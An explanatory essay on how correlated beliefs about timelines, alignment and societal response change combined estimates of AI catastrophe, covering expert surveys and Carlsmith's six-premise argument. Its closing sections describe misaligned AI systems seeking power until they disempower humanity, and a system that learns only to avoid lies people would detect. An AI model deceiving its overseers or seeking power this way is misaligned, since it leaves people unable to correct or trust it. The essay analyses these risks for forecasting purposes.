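# How correlated beliefs about AI timelines, alignment and society's response change estimates of AI catastrophe

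## How dependence changes a combined estimate

An estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe usually combines several smaller estimates. The first is a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated level of ability. The second is takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build powerful AI that reliably does what its developers intend. Societal response is what governments, companies and the public do about the danger, including after a warning shot (a visible harmful or alarming AI event that falls short of catastrophe). The final outcome being estimated is existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable scale.

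The forecaster estimates the probability of each part and then combines the estimates, usually by multiplying them. The result depends on how the parts are related. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years may, for the same reasons, expect it to improve abruptly and governments to be unprepared. Two panels can give the same average answer to every question and still produce combined estimates that differ by a factor of two, because in one panel the same people give all the pessimistic answers.

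### Joint, conditional and marginal probability

Let A stand for "powerful AI arrives this century" and C for "AI causes an existential catastrophe this century". The joint probability is the chance that both happen:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of C on the assumption that A occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition, which is the same equation turned round:

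P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A)

The marginal probability of C is its chance with nothing else assumed, and it adds up the ways in which C can come about:

P(C) = P(A and C) + P(not-A and C)

If a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of arriving, and a 30% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives, the joint probability of arrival and catastrophe is 18%. AI catastrophe without arrival is close to impossible under most definitions, so the marginal probability of catastrophe is also about 18%. The 30% and the 18% are the same opinion, stated with and without the condition that AI arrives.

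Two events are independent when learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Only then can you multiply their probabilities to get the probability that both happen. Events are often not independent in a single person's beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to a fast takeoff and 50% to a failure of the safeguards, but thinks the safeguards have an 80% chance of failing in a fast takeoff and a 20% chance in a slow one. Multiplying the two 50% figures gives 25% for a fast takeoff with failed safeguards, but the correct figure is 50% × 80%, or 40%.

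This is within-person dependence, and a chain of properly conditional probabilities already allows for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on which timelines offer the most room for useful work, contains a careful chain of this kind, in which two estimators assess how likely a near-best future is if AI does not take over. For the case in which AI research and development becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, one of them gives 76% for avoiding an extreme concentration of power, 97% for then avoiding other catastrophes, 57% for good-enough values among the people with power, and 50% for avoiding later failures of reflection and bargaining. The product is 21%. Each figure assumes the earlier successes. The estimator reasons that a society that has come through a sudden takeoff intact has shown more competence than one that had an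 easier time, so the last figure should be raised more on short timelines than on long ones.

That kind of adjustment takes effort. A forecaster who uses a marginal probability where the chain requires a conditional one will get 25% again in the takeoff example, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

### Averaging a panel

In a panel, answers can also be correlated between people, meaning that members who give high answers to one question tend to give high (or low) answers to another. Averaging each step across the panel before multiplying discards this between-person correlation, even if every member correctly conditioned each step on the earlier ones.

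In a panel of two, one person gives 90% for arrival and 50% for catastrophe given arrival, and the other gives 30% and 10%. The averages for the two questions are 60% and 30%, and their product is 18%. Multiplying each person's answers first gives individual risks of 45% and 3%, which average 24%. If the two people swapped their answers on catastrophe, the average for each question would stay the same, and so would the product of 18%. But the individual risks would be 9% and 15%, which average 12%.

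An identity accounts for all three numbers:

mean of products = product of means + covariance

Covariance is the average, over the panel, of each person's distance from the mean on one question multiplied by their distance from the mean on the other, with distances below the mean counted as negative. Before the swap, one person is 30 and 20 percentage points above the two means and the other is 30 and 20 points below, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. After the swap, it is minus 6. Its size depends on how far apart people are as well as on how strongly their answers correlate. If one person gives 61% and 31% and the other gives 59% and 29%, their answers correlate perfectly, but the covariance adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the combined estimate.

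Longer chains can make the gap much wider. If one person gives 90% to each of six steps and another gives 30%, the average for each step is 60%, and multiplying those averages gives 4.7%. Multiplying each person's estimates first gives 53% and 0.07%, which average 26.6%. Real disagreements are often less one-sided. Of Forethought's two estimators, one is slightly higher on the first two of four steps and the other is much higher on the last two. Averaging their 2027 figures step by step and then multiplying gives 11.8%, while averaging their two products gives 12.7%.

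Whether to multiply or average first depends on the kind of disagreement. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which common rules for combining probabilities give the correct answer. Averaging is correct when one of several alternative cases applies and nobody knows which. For the panel of two, this means supposing that one member is right about everything, with even odds on which one, and the answer is 24%. Under the same supposition, AI is three times as likely to arrive if the member who gave arrival 90% is right as it is if the member who gave it 30% is right. If AI does arrive, the first member therefore has a 75% chance of being the one who is right. The probability of catastrophe given arrival is then 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%, and multiplying this by the 60% chance of arrival also gives 24%. The 18% figure is too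 low under this supposition because it uses the plain average of 30%, which leaves out the update on arrival. Correlation between people's answers to the two questions thus makes the questions dependent for anyone unsure whom to believe.

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object to averaging of this sort. They consider a coin whose chance of heads is between 10% and 50%, with tosses that do not influence each other. The chance of two heads in a row is 1% at one extreme and 25% at the other, which average to 13%. But the average chance of heads is 30%, which would make the chance of two heads 9% if the tosses were independent. The four-point gap is again the covariance, here of the chance of heads with itself. The averaged opinion therefore does not treat the tosses as independent, even though both original opinions do. Kyburg and Pittarelli also show that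 an opponent can exploit somebody who bets on the averaged figures. The opponent sells them a $100 ticket on two heads for $13 and buys from them a $150 ticket on heads-then-tails for $25.50. Both prices are fair by the averaged figures, but the opponent expects a profit whenever the coin's chance of heads is strictly between 10% and 50%.

The profit peaks at $10 when the true chance of heads is 30%, and falls to zero at 10% and at 50%. So someone who bets using the averaged figures loses nothing if one of the two opinions is exactly right, but loses money if the truth lies between them. Similarly, 18% is the correct figure for the AI panel if each forecaster is equally likely to be right about each step, independently of the other steps. A worldview mixture, which takes a weighted average of the conclusions of a few internally consistent pictures of AI, assumes that opinions about different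 steps go together. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* instead combines different people's answers to different steps, and summarises the results with the geometric mean of odds, which gives very small answers more influence than a plain average does.

### All of several steps, or at least one route

Up to this point catastrophe has needed every step in a chain. Positive dependence, the tendency of events to occur together, raises the chance that all of them do. It lowers the chance that at least one does, because the events overlap instead of covering different possibilities. For two events the relation is exact:

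P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With three events at 10% each, the figures are:

| How the events relate | All three occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 30% |
| Independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

If a disaster requires all three events, the risk rises from 0.1% when they are independent to 10% when they always occur together. If any one of them is enough, the risk falls from 27.1% to 10%. The individual probabilities determine only the limits of the combined risk. For two events, as Tammet and colleagues point out, the chance of at least one is no lower than the larger probability and no higher than the sum of the two, capped at 100%.

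Routes to an AI disaster often share a premise, which puts the probability that at least one occurs between the values for independent routes and for routes that always occur together. Suppose that alignment fails with probability 20%, and that two routes are possible only after such a failure, each then occurring with probability 50%, independently of the other. Each route has an overall probability of 10%. Both occur with probability 20% × 50% × 50% = 5%, so at least one occurs with probability 10% + 10% − 5% = 15%. The result would be 19% if the routes were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Tammet and colleagues give the general formula for two routes, c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s, where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities of the routes and s is the probability of the premise they share. With three or more routes, the overlap between each pair is not enough to calculate the combined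 probability, so the forecaster has to track which premises each route uses.

Estimates built from required stages and those built from alternative routes can both mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many required stages, sets each probability a little too low, and gets a tiny product even though every input looked moderate. Ten stages at 90% each multiply to 35%, but lowering each to 80% reduces the product to 11%. An argument from many alternative routes can make the opposite error by counting overlapping routes as independent. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance of at least one, but if all ten describe the same route, the chance is 5%.

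Safeguards can be treated like steps that must all occur, because protection fails only when every safeguard fails. *What are the odds?* (2025), an essay on existential risk from AI, notes that a model may count four layers of protection when there are only two, because the layers are not independent. A full estimate often includes several routes to catastrophe, each with several safeguards. Correlation among safeguards raises the total estimate, while correlation among routes lowers it, and which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

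### Observing an event and bringing it about

A conditional probability gives the chance of one event after learning that another has happened, which can differ from its chance if someone makes the other event happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency leads her to eat bananas and also gives her migraines. She has the deficiency with probability 20%. With it, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; without it, both chances are 10%. An observer who sees her eat a banana should put the chance of a migraine at about 65%, against 12% if she doesn't eat one, because eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency. But bananas don't cause her migraines, so if she decides whether to eat one regardless of her condition, the chance is 26% either way.

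Arrival dates can work in the same way. In an invented example, powerful AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it has an 80% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it is hard, those chances are 20% and 10%. The date itself does not affect the risk. Somebody who sees AI arrive early should then put the chance of catastrophe at 26%, and somebody who sees it arrive late should put it at 14%. A treaty that forces a late arrival leaves the estimate at its original 20%, because the treaty does not make AI harder to build.

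Forethought gives reasons to think that when powerful AI arrives is closely linked to how it is developed, and so to how dangerous it is. If each improvement in AI is difficult, slow or expensive, powerful AI will both arrive later and take off more slowly. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very likely have done it, with software driving most of the acceleration. An early date could also be a reason to expect less danger, because very early AI would probably come from current methods, which start from human text and may therefore be unusually safe. Forethought still judges that the risk of an AI takeover is probably lower on longer timelines. This is partly because more time allows more safety research and more general knowledge, and a deliberate delay could provide some of both. But a delay would not change the part of the judgment that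 rests on what an early date implies about how developers built the AI.

Conditional prediction markets, where bets count only if a stated event happens, have the same limitation. Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* cites a market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thinks clashes over the zone probably explain the difference. But the prices fit equally well with another explanation, that declaring a zone would have shown NATO's leaders to be aggressive and likely to take other dangerous steps.

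The wording of a question can move a forecaster from one reading to the other. In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, a character called Alice has a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) that is 50 years away if she imagines a world where nuclear war cannot happen, and 33 years away if she conditions on no nuclear war happening before AGI. Both medians follow from the same beliefs. The condition favours early dates because an early AGI leaves less time for a war to happen first. (Constant yearly chances reproduce both figures if war is half as likely in any year as AGI.) Two people with Alice's beliefs could therefore give dates 17 years apart in answer to a survey question that begins "assuming no other catastrophe".

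## The 2023 survey of AI researchers: extinction if human-level AI arrives

The most widely quoted figure for the risk of extinction from AI is 5%. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Only one of the survey's risk questions assumed that human-level AI will arrive, so the 5% may or may not be conditional on that assumption, depending on the question.

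Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and offered each of them $50 to take part. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded. To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to a random fraction of the respondents. On several topics it also assigned different wordings at random, so answers to two wordings should differ only because of the wording or by chance. Some questions have only a few hundred answers because only a fraction of respondents saw them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it.

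### When researchers expect human-level AI

The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), also called human-level machine intelligence, when machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The average of 1,714 forecasts gives a 10% chance that HLMI will be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 respondents forecast the full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to occupations instead of tasks. Their average forecast gives a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

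That gap of about 70 years is hard to explain, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the respondents forecasting full automation had first thought about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Some may also have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

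The format of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers. Among people who gave probabilities, the median respondent assigned HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, but full automation of labour only a 10% chance within 50 years. Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (full automation of labour) as two framings of one question, pools the answers with equal weight, and takes the median forecast for each year, whereas Grace and colleagues took the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled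 forecasts vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048.

There is no strong reason to treat either 2047 or 2073 as the date researchers really believe. Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling the two framings is an improvement, but has very little confidence in using the median. The choice of date still affects how people read the survey. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite it, and seven gave a figure for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI figure, which is earlier.

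### Four questions about catastrophe

Every respondent was asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These questions differed in the cause or the period they covered.

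| Question | What it assumes | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run: HLMI has an extremely bad effect | HLMI exists at some point | None | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| General: future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | Nothing | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control: human inability to control advanced AI causes it | Nothing | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
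| 100-year: future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Nothing | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Only the long-run question is conditional on HLMI existing. Answers to the other three should reflect any doubt that HLMI will ever exist. In the 100-year question, the catastrophe must happen within 100 years, and HLMI could arrive at any time before the catastrophe.

Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, for which the question gave extinction as the example. The sentence "if human-level AI arrives, the chance of extinction is 5%" is a loose version of this result. AI Impacts says it is not entirely clear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and some wrote in disasters other than extinction. Answers to this question also varied widely, with 38% of respondents giving at least 10% and one in ten giving at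 least 25%.

All four questions leave open how society responds to the danger, so a respondent has to average over futures in which governments restrain AI companies and futures in which they don't. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, removed some of that uncertainty by asking the audience of a book talk at Harvard the general question with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely without outside intervention. Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% band. The added assumption probably raised the answers, but there is no way to tell by how much, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The effect could be large in principle. Someone who puts the risk at 50% without intervention and 10% with it, and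 thinks the two cases equally likely, should answer 50% to the Harvard version and 30% to the original.

### A conditional probability without a date

The survey doesn't support multiplying the long-run 5% by the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 to get a 2.5% probability that HLMI arrives by 2047 and turns out extremely badly.

One problem is that the 5% applies to HLMI arriving at any time. A respondent who answers coherently is averaging over a private timeline:

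P(bad | HLMI at some point) = sum over periods of P(HLMI arrives in that period | it arrives at some point) × P(bad | it arrives in that period)

Suppose a respondent is sure that HLMI will arrive eventually and thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives by 2047. They put the risk of a bad outcome at 15% if it arrives by then and 3% if it arrives later, so their answer to the long-run question is 9%. Multiplying 9% by 50% gives a 4.5% chance of a bad outcome from HLMI that arrives by 2047, but the respondent's actual figure is 50% × 15%, or 7.5%. If the two risks were swapped, the respondent would still answer 9%, but their actual figure would be 1.5%.

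Another problem is that the median answers on arrival and on risk may come from different people. For example, three respondents might give HLMI by 2047 probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% and, in the same order, give a bad outcome probabilities of 20%, 1% and 5% if HLMI arrives by then. The medians are 50% and 5%, and their product is 2.5%. The respondents' individual products are 18%, 0.5% and 0.5%, none of which is close to 2.5%. The median of these products is 0.5% and the mean is 6.3%.

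The two survey questions also don't quite match. Respondents forecast when HLMI would be feasible, assuming science continued undisrupted, but they estimated the risk assuming HLMI would actually exist. The 50% by 2047 is a point on a mean curve, while the 5% is a median. Multiplying the 5% by the 20% that Adamczewski's pooled curve gives for 2048 would yield 1% instead of 2.5%.

### What a valid calculation would need

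For a valid calculation, each forecaster would have to give the probability that HLMI arrives in each of several periods, the probability of catastrophe if it arrives in that period, and the probability of an AI catastrophe without HLMI. The total for one person is then:

P(catastrophe) = sum over periods of P(HLMI arrives in that period) × P(catastrophe | it arrives in that period) + P(AI catastrophe and HLMI never arrives)

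The last step is to average across people. Two later exercises provide parts of this. A group of superforecasters (generalist forecasters with strong records on short-range questions) estimated risk conditional on AGI by 2070, and the forecaster Eli Lifland broke risk down by when AGI arrives.

The 2023 data can still be used to answer the narrower question of whether researchers who expect HLMI soon also tend to expect it to go badly. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post that reproduces the results, links to the full anonymised responses. Nearly everyone who forecast HLMI also answered the long-run question, so anyone can pair each person's two answers and calculate the covariance.

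A rough calculation shows how much a correlation between people's answers on arrival and risk could matter. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean probability of HLMI within 40 years is 54.6% among respondents who gave probabilities. Multiplying this by the 9% mean on the long-run question gives 4.9%. If we assume standard deviations of 35 percentage points for arrival and 13 for risk, and a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.35 × 0.13 × 0.3, or about 1.4 percentage points. Adding this raises the combined figure to 6.3%. A correlation of minus 0.3 would lower it to 3.5%. This corrects for disagreement between people, but still treats each person's risk as the same for every arrival date.

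The published results contain only one piece of evidence that researchers who expect HLMI earlier also see more risk, and it is weak. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, and their median across the extinction questions was 10%, against 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. But on the long-run question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region. Differences between regions are also little evidence that the two beliefs go together among researchers from the same region.

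Adding more parts to the calculation quickly reduces the sample. Grace and colleagues also asked about takeoff speed, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years. Only 281 people answered the two-year question. Because the team assigned questions independently, probably no more than about 170 of them also forecast when HLMI would arrive.

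### Where the answers are inconsistent

Extinction caused by a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so nobody should give the control question a higher probability than the general question. Yet the control question had a median answer of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general question.

Different people answered the two questions, but random assignment makes their answers comparable. If every researcher would give the control question a probability no higher than the other question's, its mean and median across all researchers would be no higher either, and the sample could show the reverse only by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 3.2-point difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, based on the published standard deviations and sample sizes. The 2022 survey had much smaller groups but the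 same pattern, with a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5% for the control question, compared with 5% and 15.7% for the other.

This is good evidence that at least some researchers would give the narrower event a higher probability than the broader one. It doesn't show which researchers would do so, because nobody saw both questions, and it doesn't show which figure is closer to what researchers would say after more thought. The increase in the median from 5% to 10% also makes the difference look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the share who gave at least 10% varied only between 41% and 51% across the three extinction questions.

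Naming a specific cause may make an event easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Alternatively, some respondents may have read the control question as asking for the chance of extinction if humans are unable to control AI. Under that reading, a higher number would be justified and consistent with their other answer.

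The 100-year question doesn't have this problem. Its mean is slightly below that of the general question, as it should be for a narrower event. AI Impacts relies on this nesting when it combines the three groups. It reasons that people who give at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, or to extinction through loss of control, must also give at least 5% to extinction from AI at any time. This follows if respondents are coherent, but on the control question they seem not to be, and people who gave it 10% might have given the general question less. The 5% median on the general question is better evidence because it doesn't need this inference.

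A larger but less noticed discrepancy is that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% assuming HLMI exists, while the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% without that assumption. If only HLMI could cause such a catastrophe, the second figure should be lower. Less capable AI might also cause one, perhaps before HLMI could exist, but this can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Someone who gave both mean answers and thought HLMI had an 80% chance of ever existing would have to put the risk at 45% in a world without HLMI.

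The format of the answers is a likelier reason. For the long-run question people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, while for the general question they wrote a single number. Here the same people answered both, so the public dataset could show how many of them contradicted themselves. (The medians agree, at 5%, which means that the discrepancy comes mainly from people with high answers.)

Question format can have much larger effects than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated extinction risk from AI. Some answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others'. AI Impacts doubts that the 5% median comes from researchers whose real estimates are that low, because a researcher who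 means one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. This seems right for the researchers as a group, although nobody has tested them with the "1 in X" format.

### Objections to the survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who declined to take part in the survey, objects that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI, which not every researcher expects. Respondents can answer a conditional question without believing the condition, so the question isn't flawed, but the objection has force when news stories leave the condition out, as they often do. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, partly because the scenarios specified neither a mechanism for extinction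 nor a date for the AI. The missing date also makes the long-run answer unusable in a multiplication.

The response rate was low, so worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of the people who began the survey finished it. It adds that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and AI Impacts thinks a fully representative sample would have expected AI sooner and rated it as riskier. Some bias is still possible, but it would be surprising if the 5% median came mostly from a worried minority.

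### Other surveys of researchers

A similar question about the long-run effects of HLMI produced a different figure in 2019, when the median respondent in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, put the chance of extinction at 2%. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, and according to its FAQ, the results are coming soon.

A very different figure, 3%, was in the news in the spring of 2026. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) traces it to an article by Elizabeth Gibney in *Nature* on 21 April. The figure originally comes from a survey that a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?"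 and sorted 3,718 free-text answers into categories by hand. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

So 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry. It isn't a probability of catastrophe or, despite the Intelligibberish headline, the share of researchers who worry about catastrophe at all. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still be most worried about misinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, 86% of the 2023 respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many of them gave extinction a chance of 5% or more. The choice of categories also affects the 3% figure. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, puts existential risk at 3.4% and alignment and control,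 a separate category, at 4.0%, and writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking experts for probabilities hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts replies that its sampling was better, and compares its 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey, while the 4% counts only the responses they analysed. The open question has a more basic limitation, which is that it produces a ranking of worries, with no probabilities to use in a combined estimate.

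*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Familiarity with AI safety could therefore affect experts' answers to several questions and make those answers correlated, though people may also read about safety because they are already worried.

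Views about how society should respond may have changed since the 2023 survey, in which 35% of respondents thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so their results don't measure a trend precisely.

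### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a three-year panel that repeatedly surveys the same people, including more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. Researchers can use the repeated answers to study dependence by seeing which of a person's beliefs change together. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that roughly half of the total variation comes from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts and half from disagreement between experts. With that much disagreement, correlations between people's answers could noticeably change a combined estimate.

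One of the panel's best-known results, a figure of 23% for rapid AI progress, is easy to misread. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of panel members would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. FRI at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but critics objected that it was a predicted share of the vote. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), FRI's launch post, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

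The objection is correct, because the vote share equals a probability only if forecasters report averages and expect the panel to be unanimous whatever happens. One forecaster may be certain that progress will be somewhere between moderate and rapid, and that 23% of the panel will choose rapid. Another may see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23% if the second reports the average share, but only the second gives rapid any chance, 23%, of being the most popular choice. The second might instead report the single most likely share, which would be zero.

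Asking about votes lets FRI score the answers even though the scenarios are vague. But the 23% can't be used as the arrival probability in an estimate of catastrophe. The scenarios are also broad. People choose the best match, so the slow scenario includes any future with even less progress than it describes.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a later wave of the panel also asked members for their AGI timelines and the timing of a rapid-progress scenario. Forecasts of dates are easier to use in a combined estimate, but they can also be conditional. If someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving this century, and their median date is 2060 assuming it does, they give it only a 30% chance of arriving by 2060.

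### The same question put to language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Kauk requested a probability, a 90% interval, a most likely cause and a short explanation from each model, and repeated every query five times. The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

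More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Estimates from newer models were no higher than those from older ones, but they were closer together. More time to reason hardly changed a model's estimate, though it raised the upper end of the interval.

The agreement amounts to fewer than 241 separate pieces of evidence for 10%, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. Those collections probably include the published results of the 2023 survey, and 18% of the models' explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk also concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent.

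Replacing a panel of researchers with the models would also remove most of the disagreement. The standard deviation of the models' answers is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers' answers. If the models' timelines varied as much as the researchers' and had the same correlation with risk, the covariance term would be only a fifth as large.

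## Carlsmith's six premises and the superforecasters' answers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, splits one route to catastrophe into six premises. It gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The questions in the 2023 survey don't form a chain of conditional probabilities like this.

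The route starts with what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. In this argument, a system is misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

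| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
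| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so it need not involve extinction. The 5% is a marginal probability, which allows for the 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If somebody can, the probability is 5.1% / 65%, or about 8%.

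In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small changes to the premises are enough to double the product if they all go in the same direction. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives just over 10%. Carlsmith got about 1% with low-end values for every premise and about 40% with high-end values.

### Imagining the world of the fifth premise

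To estimate the probability of the fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world where alignment has proved hard, people have deployed misaligned systems anyway, and those systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. The 40% is the chance of disempowerment in that world, which may be very different from today's.

When a premise assumes that certain events have happened, the forecaster should also treat those events as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling dangerous AI. The chance of failures on the trillion-dollar scale is 40% if institutions are competent and 90% if they are incompetent, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%. The chance that such failures then lead to disempowerment is 10% under competent institutions and 50% under incompetent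 ones. A forecaster who still thinks competence and incompetence are equally likely will answer 30% to premise 5. But the failures are evidence of incompetence and raise its probability from 50% to 69%, so the right answer is 38%.

Warnings and society's response both affect premises 4 and 5, though neither has a separate premise. In Carlsmith's sense, a warning shot occurs when a comparatively weak system tries to seek power, perhaps in a controlled test, and people notice and correct the attempt. Carlsmith expects a good number of these before any failure as large as premise 4 describes. Premise 4 can then come true only if people respond inadequately, and the possibility that they respond well is one reason Carlsmith gives it a 35% chance of being false.

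Carlsmith doubts that warnings would be enough even if AI improved gradually. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will detect, so warnings could become rarer while the underlying problem remains. Some developers may also carry on for profit or advantage, which puts pressure on the more cautious ones. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, which was still getting worse in 2021 even though scientists made the first greenhouse calculations in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s.

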